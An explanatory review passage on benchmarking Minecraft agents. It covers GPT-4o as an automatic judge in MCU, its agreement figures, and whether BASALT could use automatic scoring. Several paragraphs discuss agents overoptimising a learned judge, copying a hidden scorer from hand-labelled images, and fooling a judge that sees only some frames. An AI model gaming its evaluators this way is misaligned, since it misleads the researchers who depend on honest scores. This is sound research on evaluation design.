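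*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4o, a vision-language model that takes images and text, to grade Minecraft videos. GPT-4o first writes grading criteria for the task. It then looks at every 30th frame and grades the video on six aspects, including task progress, efficiency and creativity, using five levels from 0 to 1. Labelling 30 samples this way cost about an eighth as much as using people and took about a fifth of the time.

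To see whether the judge agreed with people, the researchers hired 20 expert Minecraft players to compare videos of the same task. They measured agreement by the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's picks that were correct with the share of correct answers it picked, and is 100 for a perfect judge. The paper's headline figure of 91.5 percent agreement is the average F1 score over the six aspects. The score for task progress, the aspect closest to the question BASALT's judges answered, was 84.

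| | Surviving | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |

MineCLIP is an older model that other researchers fine-tuned on Minecraft videos. Random guessing would score around 50 if each of the two videos were equally likely to be the better one, so beating MineCLIP is not very impressive. GPT-4o's worst category was crafting, which Zheng and colleagues say requires attention to small details.

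The scores also leave out the hardest cases, where the expert called a tie or said that both attempts were bad. They cover only the 236 pairs in which the expert preferred one video. BASALT's judges declared many draws, so an automated judge for that competition would have to handle those too. MCU's videos showed both people and agents playing, and telling a person's play from an agent's may be easier than ranking two similar agents.

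A second experiment avoids the problem of ties by grading one video at a time. For progress on the task, the correlation between GPT-4o's grades and people's was 0.78, compared with 0.83 between one person's grades and another's. For creativity the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. The judge therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, which is better support for it than the 91.5 percent. (Creativity had the lowest correlation of the six aspects but a perfect F1 score of 100 in the paired comparisons, a sign that those pairs may have been easy.)

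On MCU's waterfall task, however, the judge gave partial credit even to agents that hadn't been told to make a waterfall. Two versions of VPT that received no instructions scored 0.20 and 0.25, while the other two agents, which received the goal as text and as a video, scored 0.05 and 0.15. The VPT agents perhaps earned credit by using whatever items they started with. A low but positive score is therefore poor evidence that an agent understood its goal.

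### Whether the judge can stay out of training

Shah objected to automatic evaluation because anyone could turn it into a reward function. For example, a team could run an automatic judge after every practice episode and train its agent to raise the score.

MCU's software supports his point, since it lets users train agents by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores. But MCU undermines BASALT's assumption that a task can't be evaluated automatically if its reward is hard to write. GPT-4o can score a waterfall without anyone having defined a good one in code, so such tasks can have an automatic reward, although it is a learned one.

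An agent trained on that reward might overoptimise it, as language models did with learned rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiments. MCU's agreement figures don't show how serious this would be, because the videos came from people and existing agents that had not been trained to get high scores from GPT-4o. A judge that sees only one frame in 30 might also miss a trick that a person watching the whole video would notice.

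One reply to Shah is that a scorer could use internal game data that entrants can't get, and he accepted this in principle. Minecraft's simulator tracks the position of every block and animal, so a hidden program could check that a pen is closed and holds two animals of the same kind. Entrants could not run this program during training, so the score would stay separate from the reward.

With enough labelled images, a team could still build a rough copy of such a concealed scorer without breaking BASALT's rules. One reader of Shah's newsletter imagined a team training a network to predict the simulator's internal data from the images, then using the predictions in place of that data. The rules forbid taking the data from the simulator to train such a network, but a team could label images by hand, as KAIROS and GoUp did to recognise caves and animals.

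The same reader suggested using an automatic evaluation for a while and then changing it. This would give agents less time to adapt to one scorer's weaknesses, but scores from before and after the change would no longer be comparable. Keeping the evaluation's code secret also wouldn't fix mistakes in it.

### Designs that combine the two

Milani and colleagues added a fifth task to BASALT, ObtainDiamondShovel, which has a coded reward. The agent earns a reward each time it gets the next item it needs to make a diamond shovel. The task is harder than the established benchmark of obtaining a diamond because the agent must then craft the shovel.

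A team can use this task to check its code quickly without paying judges. It can also train a reward model on feedback about the shovel and compare it with the true reward, as Gleave and colleagues did in their maze. The task is limited because a shovel has a clear recipe, unlike a suitable village house. Hussenot and colleagues' settings often transferred badly even between simulated robots, so success with the shovel may not carry over to the other four tasks.

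The shovel task could also test the judges. Organisers could show people videos of two attempts and check whether they prefer the one with the higher reward, which isn't possible for BASALT's other tasks because they have no such reward. This would identify judges who don't watch the videos or don't know the game, but a judge could pass and still be poor at judging which house looks better.

In a proposal on an online forum, people would provide the feedback and code would do the scoring. Researchers would ask people to get as many points as they can in a video game that is new to them, and record them playing. A learning algorithm would receive what the players saw and did, but not their points. It would then play the game, preferably with the on-screen score hidden, and the researchers would compare its points with those of other algorithms.

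The players should be clearly bad at the game, so that an algorithm that only copies them also scores badly. To score much higher than the players, an algorithm would have to work out what they were trying to do. Demonstrations from an agent trained on the hidden reward are an easier test, since copying an expert closely is enough for a high score. Another participant replied that recordings of people playing Atari games already exist, and that some researchers have tested reward learning on them. The original proposer complained that there were no standard rules for doing so.

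The proposer also described a harder version with a second player, a program that imitates a human. The AI system under test would see the game from a different viewpoint and have to help this player earn points. It would receive no recordings and no score, so it would have to infer the player's goal during the game.

Both versions use real human mistakes and an exact score, and neither has a judge for an agent to fool. But both assume that the players are trying to score points. Like the contractors who judged Pong for Ibarz and colleagues, novices might care about something else, such as staying alive as long as possible. An algorithm that correctly inferred this goal would get a low score. Researchers could look for such cases by asking the players afterwards to watch the agent, without seeing its score, and say whether it was doing what they had been trying to do.
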